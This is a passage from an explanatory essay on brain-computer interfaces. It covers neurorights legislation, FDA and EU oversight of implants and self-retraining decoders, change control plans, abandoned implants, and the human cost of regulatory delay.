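5. protection from neurotechnological interventions of the mind and from unauthorised access to, or manipulation of, brain activity
6. protection from unauthorised changes to "mental functions critical to personality"

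The last of these is close to the right to psychological continuity that Ienca and Andorno proposed. The act defines none of these terms and has no enforcement clause, although in February Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) had listed the bill among the few that would let individuals sue. A state advisory council has until January 15, 2027 to recommend definitions and further protections.

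By mid-2026 Delaware's legislature had also passed a neural rights bill, but it had not yet become law, according to Pluribus News. The Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul has a law similar to Chile's, heise online's *Consumer protection* reports.

The United States has no federal neural data law. Three Democratic senators introduced the *Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025* (MIND Act) in September 2025. It would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, a year to study the subject and propose a framework, including uses to prohibit even when a person consents. Federal agencies would later have to follow binding guidance on their own use of neurotechnology. The bill would create no individual rights. PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025* listed the bill as still in committee in June 2026, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the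 current term ends in early January 2027.

The broadest agreement is a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology that UNESCO adopted in November 2025. It calls on member states to require an explicit opt-in or another legal basis before anyone collects or shares neural data, except in life-threatening emergencies. It would make the use of neurotechnology at work strictly voluntary. It also covers eye tracking, heart rate and other data that could reveal a mental state. The recommendation isn't legally binding, though Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* notes that it is addressed to companies and research organisations as well as states. Dafna Feinholz, UNESCO's head of bioethics, told UN News (2025) that people need transparency and redress, but they can't get redress under the recommendation until their country writes it into law.

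### The argument for new rights

The case for neurorights has roughly these steps:

1. Existing rights leave part of the mind unprotected.
2. Neurotechnology makes that gap pressing.
3. New rights would close it.
4. Governments should therefore recognise new rights.

Ienca and Andorno argue that privacy law was built for information that exists outside a person, whereas brain data are hard to separate from the brain activity that produces them, which people can't filter. They also argue that European law treats mental integrity mainly as mental health, which leaves out unauthorised changes to how a brain works.

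Critics reply that the existing rights are broad enough. Ienca and Andorno themselves accept that, in principle, privacy law could cover decoded brain data. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues note that Chile's judges could have classed brain data as sensitive by interpretation, as European lawyers once did with genetic data. They still consider data-protection law inadequate because it deals with separate pieces of data, not with what someone can infer from them.

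Spichak reports that some experts think the neurorights movement undermines existing rights. This could happen if a new right to mental privacy weakened freedom of thought. International law treats freedom of thought as absolute, whereas most privacy rights have exceptions. Ienca and Andorno see some reason to allow compulsory brain scans, with a warrant, when someone is suspected of a serious crime. They leave the question open, partly because such scans could undermine the right not to incriminate oneself. If freedom of thought already forbids these scans, a right to mental privacy with exceptions might protect suspects less.

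Chile's experience suggests that the larger gap is in the detailed rules. The country had a new constitutional right and a favourable judgment, but still no agency with clear authority over a consumer headset.

The second premise depends on how urgent the threat is. Ienca and Andorno cite an experiment in which magnetic stimulation temporarily changed people's religious beliefs and their reactions to criticism of their country. They also cite warnings that attackers could take control of brain stimulators. But they accept the philosopher James Nickel's test that a new human right must respond to a threat that is both common and serious. Threats to mental privacy seldom meet both conditions today, because very few people have the implants that could expose the most, and the headsets that many more can buy reveal little about their wearers' thoughts. Victory warns against "neurohype", or exaggerated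 claims about what the technology can do.

In Route Fifty's *States pass privacy laws to protect brain data collected by devices* (2025), Cathy Kipp, the legislator who sponsored Colorado's law, asks what someone could read in five years from data collected today. That concern is a good reason to limit storage now, but a weaker reason to create a broad right against changes to personality, because that harm doesn't accumulate in stored data.

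Vague definitions are a problem for the third premise. Ienca and Andorno cite the legal scholar Philip Alston's requirement that a new right be precise enough to create identifiable duties. A right to psychological continuity is hard to define that precisely. A successful treatment for depression may change a patient's habits and preferences, which is partly why she wants it. Her consent distinguishes this from manipulation, but if the treatment device keeps learning, it is unclear what she has consented to.

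"Neural data" is also hard to define. Victory points out that a very broad definition could cover keyboards, because typing depends on signals from the brain to the fingers. A narrow definition would leave out heart rate and breathing, which may reveal as much about someone's emotions. UNESCO and the MIND Act's sponsors include such data, but this makes their definitions very broad.

Critics also fear that rights lose their force as they multiply, because people start to regard them as wishes. Ienca and Andorno reply that cognitive liberty can't add to this inflation, since every other freedom depends on it. That isn't convincing, because every freedom also depends on sleep, and such dependence isn't enough to justify a new right. They also acknowledge that mental integrity and psychological continuity may overlap. Vermont's act illustrates the danger of inflation, since it lists six rights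 and states no remedy for violating any of them.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion might not follow, because new restrictions could burden the people who most need the technology. Speech decoders improve with more recordings, so fewer companies might be able to build good ones if neural data were as hard to trade as organs. Repeated consent forms are also a nuisance for someone who can barely communicate when the device is off. Lawmakers have avoided some of these problems. Connecticut's exception for necessary processing should let a speech implant work without constantly asking for permission, and UNESCO combines its restrictions with a call for fair access.

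Disabled users may care most about the right to use neurotechnology, a part of cognitive liberty that Ienca and Andorno set aside. Protection from intrusive devices doesn't help someone whose speech implant has stopped working because its maker no longer supports it. The MIND Act would at least require the FTC to consider long-term support and maintenance after trials end.

### Three failures and the available remedies

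Human rights treaties bind states, so a BCI user with a complaint against a company usually needs a national law, or a court willing to apply a constitutional right to a private business, as Chile's did.

Suppose a woman using an inner-speech decoder silently rehearses an insult, and the device speaks it to her visitor. This involves her mental privacy, because she agreed to let the device decode her inner speech but not to let it reveal every sentence. If the manufacturer could have required a separate signal before the device spoke, her complaint is against the manufacturer. The case doesn't involve mental integrity as Ienca and Andorno define it, because nothing altered her brain activity.

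In Chile, she could ask a court to order the recording deleted, and probably the decoded sentence too, because it is information derived from brain activity. If Colorado's law covered the company, she could withdraw her consent and have the stored data deleted. Deletion would not undo the insult, which the visitor would still remember. If the company had proper consent and stored nothing, it might not have violated any of the four state laws. For compensation, she would probably have to rely on her contract or product liability law.

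Suppose she steers a robot arm towards a mug, changes her mind, and the copilot completes the reach. Yuste and Goering's right to agency fits this case, since she could not choose her own action. Her claim would be against whoever designed the arm so that its user couldn't reverse it. Ienca and Andorno's definitions fit badly, because the copilot moved the arm without manipulating her neural signals and nobody forced her to use it. They say that a criminal who hijacks a brain-controlled wheelchair threatens the user's mental integrity, but this is hard to reconcile with their first condition if the attacker only changes the command after it has left the brain.

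None of the four state laws gives her a remedy for the override itself. Sean Pauzauskie, medical director of the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for such laws, told Route Fifty that the laws in Colorado, California and Montana are meant to protect neural data, not to regulate the algorithms that use them. An earlier Vermont bill would have prohibited devices from bypassing people's conscious decisions without consent, according to BillTrack50, but the 2026 act has no such rule. Even under that bill, the manufacturer could have argued that she consented when she switched the copilot on. Anyone the arm injured could sue under ordinary injury law. A right of access like Montana's could help the user show what happened, if it covered the record of her commands and the copilot's.

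Finally, suppose the manufacturer updates her cursor decoder overnight without telling her, and the next morning she can no longer hit small buttons. The update again affects her agency, but not her mental privacy if it involved no new collection or use of data. California requires notice when a business uses sensitive data for certain additional purposes, but that notice is about data use, not changes in how a device behaves. Vermont's right to change one's decision about neurotechnology might let her stop using the decoder, but she wants the old version back, and the 2017 lists don't include a right to that.

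The answer would differ if the update changed a brain stimulator. New settings that she hadn't agreed to and that made her anxious would meet all three of Ienca and Andorno's conditions for a violation of mental integrity. If the settings changed her preferences without harming her, the relevant right would be psychological continuity. In Vermont she could cite the rights against unauthorised manipulation of brain activity and unauthorised changes to personality, but the act includes no procedure for enforcing them. For either device, she would probably do better to complain to the manufacturer and the medical-device regulator, which may have the power to act on a faulty update.

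## Oversight: who checks a decoder before and after it is implanted

A user whose cursor gets worse after an overnight update might complain to the regulator. The regulator's options depend on whether her implant is still in a trial or already on sale. In the United States, the FDA supervises both stages under different rules.

### From the first trial to the market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, as FDA's *Regulatory Overview for Neurological Devices* explains, and the class helps determine the route to market. A new kind of brain implant would normally be in class III, the highest. Its route looks like this:

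1. The company tests the hardware on the bench and usually in animals.
2. It applies for an IDE. The FDA generally treats implanted BCIs as significant-risk devices, so the trial needs approval from both the agency and an ethics board, which also reviews the consent form.
3. An early feasibility study puts the device in a few people while the company can still change the design.
4. A pivotal trial such as LINK tests a nearly final device against criteria fixed in advance. Permission to start one is not approval of the implant, as Silverman points out.
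5. The company applies for premarket approval, and the FDA decides whether the evidence gives reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.
6. Once the device is on sale, the manufacturer files periodic reports. It must also report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them.

The fifth step can take 12 to 18 months, according to *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a staff paper from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which advises Congress. No implantable BCI was on sale in the United States when the paper came out in September.

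During a trial, even administrative changes can need the FDA's approval. In October 2026, Paradromics announced that the agency had let it drop a rule that participants must live within four hours' drive of a trial site. A decoder that retrains itself, as T15's does, can change much more often without a new approval each time if the approved protocol already describes the retraining.

After approval, most decoding errors would go unreported under the duty to report harm. A device that produced "living" instead of "livid" would not prompt an injury report. If it wrongly produced "I want to stop treatment", the error could qualify, but only if someone discovered it.

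### What the FDA asks about the decoder

In May 2021 the FDA issued *Implanted Brain-Computer Interface (BCI) Devices for Patients with Paralysis or Amputation*, its main guidance on these implants. The recommendations aren't binding, and most concern hardware, surgery and trial design. A company should describe its leads under eight headings and its electrodes under nine. It should follow participants for at least a year, study the device in their homes, and check that caregivers can start and maintain it safely. The consent form should not lead people to overestimate their chance of benefiting.

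The recommendations about the decoder are much shorter. The company should describe its algorithms, preferably with a flow chart of inputs and outputs, and show that the software works as intended. It must revalidate the software after any change. If the software controls a wheelchair, a computer or a prosthetic arm, the risk plan should cover hazards from algorithm updates.

The company proposes and justifies its own measures of effectiveness. The FDA doesn't ask it to count unintended outputs or to separate the user's contribution from a language model's. A company could therefore propose word accuracy on a copy task as its main measure, although reviewers might ask for more.

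The FDA's general recommendation that companies look for use-related hazards could cover some decoder errors. These hazards can arise even when a device works exactly to specification, for example because the user misreads something on the screen. A fluent wrong sentence that a tired user fails to notice is a hazard of this kind. A company could test for it by planting substitutions such as "living" for "livid" in a copy task, with the participant's prior consent, and counting how many the participant catches.

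### Approving updates in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA decision before it makes a change that affects an approved implant's safety or effectiveness. That would be unworkable for a decoder that retrains every morning. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer make specified changes without a new application.

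FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* explains what such a plan should contain for devices that use AI. The FDA issued the current version in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and how often it will happen. It states whether software makes the change automatically, and whether all devices change together or each adapts to its own patient.
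- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It fixes the pass marks in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

A manufacturer that can't resolve an update's test failure must record the result and withhold the update. If it doesn't follow its plan, it may have to apply again, and the FDA can seek a seizure or a court order against a device that doesn't comply with the rules.

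The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates but regards them as more complex, and suggests limiting how far they can go. It gives six hypothetical examples, including software for ventilators and skin lesions. None involves a brain implant, and in all six the manufacturer makes the change.

These plans come only with permission to market a device, so they don't apply in trials, but the FDA has accepted a similar idea in one BCI trial. Shryock (2026), in *FDA expands device compatibility for Paradromics' brain-computer interface*, reports that participants will be able to connect their own laptops, tablets and phones without the FDA approving each device, once the company has completed an agreed testing process. This covers the equipment that receives the decoder's output, not changes to the decoder.

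### A plan for a decoder that retrains every day

Suppose a company wants to sell a speech implant with a decoder that learns the way T15's does. The table shows one plausible way to separate changes that a plan could cover from changes that would need a new review.

| Change | Likely route | Test or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the decoder to the user's new sentences each day | Approved in advance | Must pass a test on sentences kept out of training |
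| Adding names and technical terms to the vocabulary | Approved in advance | Test includes the new words and words that sound like them |
| Running on a new model of tablet | Approved in advance | Tablet meets stated specifications, with no loss of speed or accuracy |
| Using the language model's output as labels, instead of sentences the user has confirmed | New review | Changes the standard that defines a correct answer |
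| Suggesting whole replies | New review | Supplies words the user hasn't attempted |
| Decoding inner speech | New review | New use, with new privacy risks |
| Reporting signs of cognitive decline | New review | Adds a diagnostic claim |

The row on labels follows the FDA's ventilator example, in which the manufacturer's plan covered the retraining. The manufacturer still needed a new application because it had to judge correctness by a different standard from the one in its protocol. The row on cognitive decline resembles another FDA example, in which retrained monitoring software turned out to predict a crisis. The manufacturer could not advertise that ability without a new review.

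The daily test is harder to design. The FDA recommends test data that the model has never seen, generally from other sites, but no other hospital has recordings of this user's brain. The company would have to reserve some of her own prompted sentences for testing. The agency also recommends comparing each new version with both the previous version and the original. Once the signals have drifted far, as they did with T5's frozen decoder, beating the original is weak evidence that a new version works well.

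Comparing each update only with the previous day's version is also unsafe. Suppose the decoder starts with 2% of words wrong, and the rule accepts any update that is at most 0.2 percentage points worse than the last version. Thirty updates that each add 0.2 points would raise the error rate to 8%, and all would pass. If the rule also capped the error rate at 3%, the sixth update would fail.

The test also has to allow for chance. If the user reads seven reserved ten-word sentences each morning, the test covers 490 words a week. Suppose the software rejects any decoder version that gets 15 or more of these words wrong. If errors are independent, it would wrongly reject a version with a true error rate of 2% about 7% of the time, and correctly reject one with a true error rate of 4% nearly 90% of the time. The exact pass mark should come from the pivotal trial, and the company should not be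 able to relax it later without a new review.

When an update fails, the device keeps the previous version, which may also be performing poorly because the signals have changed. The plan should therefore state when the device alerts the user and when a clinician has to step in. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they can roll back an update and how they will track misdiagnoses that don't count as adverse events. For a speech implant, the equivalent of a misdiagnosis would be a wrongly decoded sentence.

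A plan like this would have helped the woman whose cursor got worse overnight, because the manufacturer would have had to test the update against a fixed standard and tell her about significant changes. If the plan included a rollback, she could also have asked for the old version back, an option that none of the neurorights proposals gives her.

### The European Union and China

In the European Union, national authorities and ethics committees supervise trials of medical devices, but no central agency approves the devices. Before selling one, the manufacturer hires a notified body, an organisation that a national government has designated to assess devices. Implanted BCIs are in the highest risk class there too, and an EU expert panel normally also examines the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence. Once the device is on sale, the manufacturer has to monitor it and report on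 its safety every year.

The EU's AI Act adds duties that fit decoders better than anything in the FDA's 2021 guidance. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if the device needs assessment by an outside organization, called a notified body. The developer must make the system log events automatically and ensure that people can override or stop it. If the system keeps learning, the developer must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs, as happens when a decoder retrains on data from its own use. Like the FDA's predetermined change control plan, the Act lets developers make changes they specified at the first assessment without a new one. Significant changes would still go to the notified body under the device rules.

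These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They may change before then, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 that most of them should no longer apply directly to medical devices.

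China has moved faster, and its regulator approved an invasive BCI called NEO in March 2026. In *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*, Chu (2026) describes NEO as the first invasive BCI cleared for clinical use anywhere. It went through a special review route for innovative devices, which offers priority and early contact with reviewers. Because NEO only operates a glove, the regulator did not have to decide how to test a language model or a decoder of free speech.

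NSCEB attributes China's speed to a coordinated national strategy, which the government set out in July 2025, but doesn't discuss the clinical evidence behind the approval. The approval date therefore shows that China's process can be quick, but not whether it was as demanding as an American one would have been. China has also begun to write standards, including one on terminology for BCI medical devices that took effect in January 2026. That standard should help reviewers and companies use words consistently, but it doesn't set minimum requirements for a decoder.

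### Further checks and what they would cost

Companies could start by reporting their assistance policy beside every accuracy figure. For a speech system, this would include the vocabulary, the language model and the weight of its prior. For a robot arm, it would include how control passes between user and copilot. He et al. propose a common framework for speech BCIs that would combine accuracy, listeners' judgments, expressiveness, conversation and performance over time. They also note that language models raise the question of "who said what". Adding results with the assistance turned down to such a framework would help answer that question. For speech, researchers can get these results from stored recordings, but for a robot arm they need to run extra live trials.

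Contribution logs would extend this to daily life. A speech system could store its best guess at each sentence with and without the language model. A robot arm could record both the user's and the copilot's commands, which would have shown which of them spilled the tea. Two versions of all 183,060 of T15's sentences would take up only about 20 megabytes. Privacy is a bigger problem than storage, because the log would also hold sentences the user never chose to speak. Users should be able to turn the log off, even though investigators would then have no record of those hours.

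Logs can't show whether the user regards a sentence as hers. To measure this, researchers could show her 20 randomly chosen sentences from the previous week, every week, and ask whether each was what she meant. Ten weeks would give 200 answers. If she rejected 5% of them, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. Her memory will sometimes fail, and she may not want to revisit private conversations. Researchers could also ask a few questions after a robot task about who seemed to be in control.

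The FDA prefers validated measures in pivotal trials but accepts unvalidated ones in early studies, so researchers could develop measures of agency and authorship now. It has also held a workshop on outcome measures for implanted BCIs, with sessions on insurers' coverage decisions and on communication devices for ALS.

The essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate* argues that every software update to decoding or stimulation should be logged, reversible and open to independent audit. An outside auditor could catch problems that a company has reason to overlook, such as test sentences that slipped into the training data. The audit would be expensive for a small company and would expose intimate recordings to more people. The privacy risk would be much smaller if the auditor ran a test program on the user's home computer and took away only the scores. Auditing a random sample of updates after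 release would cost less and avoid delaying repairs, but some bad updates would run for a while.

The essay also calls for mandatory controls that let users turn these systems on and off. Such a control can limit harm after something has gone wrong, but only if the user notices in time and the control still works. The company should test it as a separate function, including when the decoder is failing, and retest it as the user's disease progresses. For example, a woman who stops her robot arm by clenching her jaw needs another way to stop it before she loses that movement.

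None of these checks would reliably catch a conflict of interest. Suppose a speech assistant suggests restaurants that pay its manufacturer. Its accuracy is unaffected, the user approves each suggestion, and nothing unusual appears in the log. The fiduciary duties that Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose would help here, because a duty of loyalty would forbid the arrangement even if the user liked the restaurants.

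Bhattacharjee and colleagues want to build these duties into the AI itself through a "guardian model" and suitable training, backed by legislation and oversight bodies. The model and its training again depend on a measurable proxy for the user's welfare, and an error might lead the model to block a rude remark she intended to make. A legal duty on the manufacturer seems more practical. It would let her sue a company that had profited at her expense, although she would need records to prove it.

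### When support ends

All these checks assume that someone is still maintaining the device. Several companies have stopped doing so while people still had their implants.

Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, joined a trial of an implant that monitored her brain activity and warned her when a seizure was likely. *A Brain Implant Changed Her Life. Then It Was Removed Against Her Will* (Jessica Hamzelou, 2023) reports that she came to regard the device as part of herself. Its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, and surgeons removed the implant even though she and her husband had offered to remortgage their house to keep it.

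Approval of an implant doesn't guarantee that its maker will keep supporting it. *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* (Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris, 2022) describes how Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants, which more than 350 people had received. One user needed an MRI scan and could not get advice from the company. *Abandoned* (Liam Drew, 2022) covers the collapse of Autonomic Technologies, whose stimulator for cluster headaches had been implanted in more than 700 people. One user with engineering training repaired his own device to keep it working.

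Someone who speaks through an implant would be worse off, because she could also lose her main way of objecting. Leaving the implant in place avoids another operation, but the device may complicate later scans and can still cause an infection. She should be able to choose whether to have it removed, with funding for either choice.

The sponsor usually pays for the device during a trial, but it is unclear who would pay afterwards. The Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement on research ethics, calls for arrangements before a trial begins so that participants can keep an intervention that helps them, but it isn't law. NSCEB notes that Medicare and Medicaid, the large US public insurance programmes, don't currently cover implantable BCIs. Even if they paid for the surgery, they might not pay for years of software maintenance. In most circumstances, EU rules require manufacturers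 to give six months' notice before they stop supplying a device if this could cause serious harm, but these rules don't oblige anyone to maintain implants that patients already have. In 2025, China's health insurance authority created price categories for both implanting and removing BCIs.

Maintenance also becomes more expensive per person as the number of users falls. Suppose keeping a decoder secure and working takes two engineers, who cost a total of $400,000 a year. That is $2,000 per user with 200 users, but $80,000 when only five are left, which gives the company a strong financial reason to stop. If the company put part of the revenue from each sale into a fund reserved for maintenance, the last users would not have to cover these costs themselves.

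A decoder can be copied because it is software, which gives it an advantage over a retinal implant. A company could deposit its decoder with an independent body that would release it if the company failed. The deposit would need to include the retraining software and instructions as well as the current network, because a decoder that nobody updates can become very inaccurate as signals drift. It would also help to run the system on the user's own computers, as T15's does, so that shutting down a server wouldn't disable it. The user would still need parts and a technician to repair broken electronics.

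### People who cannot wait

Heavier oversight could delay devices so long that some people who need them die waiting. NSCEB argues that the FDA's process can't keep up with the technology, and *Superintelligence, Superintimate* adds that withholding a BCI that could plausibly restore someone's ability to communicate is not ethically neutral.

A simple calculation shows the force of this objection. Suppose half of the people waiting for a speech implant will die within two years, and the risk is steady. The share who die within *t* months is then

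$$1 - 0.5^{t/24}$$

A 12-month review would end too late for 29% of the people waiting for a device, and an 18-month review would end too late for 41%. With each extra three months of review, about 8% of those waiting would lose their chance of getting one.

NSCEB's own evidence of delay is weaker. NSCEB reports that new treatments for neurological conditions take an average of 11.1 years to reach approval and that only 5.9% succeed, but it takes these figures from a report on drug development. Drugs and devices go through different kinds of trials, so the figures are of little use for estimating how long a BCI would take.

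Many of the proposed checks would cause no delay. Researchers can count false activations, keep contribution logs and ask about authorship while a trial runs. Change control plans save time after approval because they replace repeated applications. Requiring researchers to validate a new agency scale before any pivotal trial could begin would cause significant delays, so agency should be a secondary outcome for now. Requiring an auditor to approve each update in advance would also cause significant delays, and could leave a user without working speech while she waited.

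Some delays also have nothing to do with safety. NSCEB recommends a single ethics review for each trial that runs at several hospitals, and clearer letters from the FDA about what is missing from an application. A US programme announced in April 2026 could cut the time between approval and national Medicare coverage from about a year to as little as two months, and NSCEB wants it to include BCIs explicitly. On the assumptions above, a quarter of the people waiting would die during an extra ten months of delay.

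The FDA suggests that companies limit trials to people who can communicate verbally or by typing, and consider excluding those who rely on a ventilator. These criteria are reasonable because participants have to give consent and report symptoms, but they could exclude many of the people with advanced ALS who need a speech implant most. Companies can propose other criteria if they justify them, for example by establishing a reliable yes-or-no signal before surgery. The FDA can also allow a seriously ill person to use an unapproved device outside a trial if the company is willing to provide it.

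People waiting for an implant may want different trade-offs. The FDA encourages companies to study patients' preferences, and recognises that someone paralysed in all four limbs may accept more risk than someone who has lost one limb. Researchers could ask patients how many more wrong sentences they would accept to get an implant six months earlier. A woman with advanced ALS might accept a lot, while a 25-year-old man with a spinal cord injury has more reason to wait for better evidence and a maintenance fund, because he may depend on the manufacturer for fifty years.
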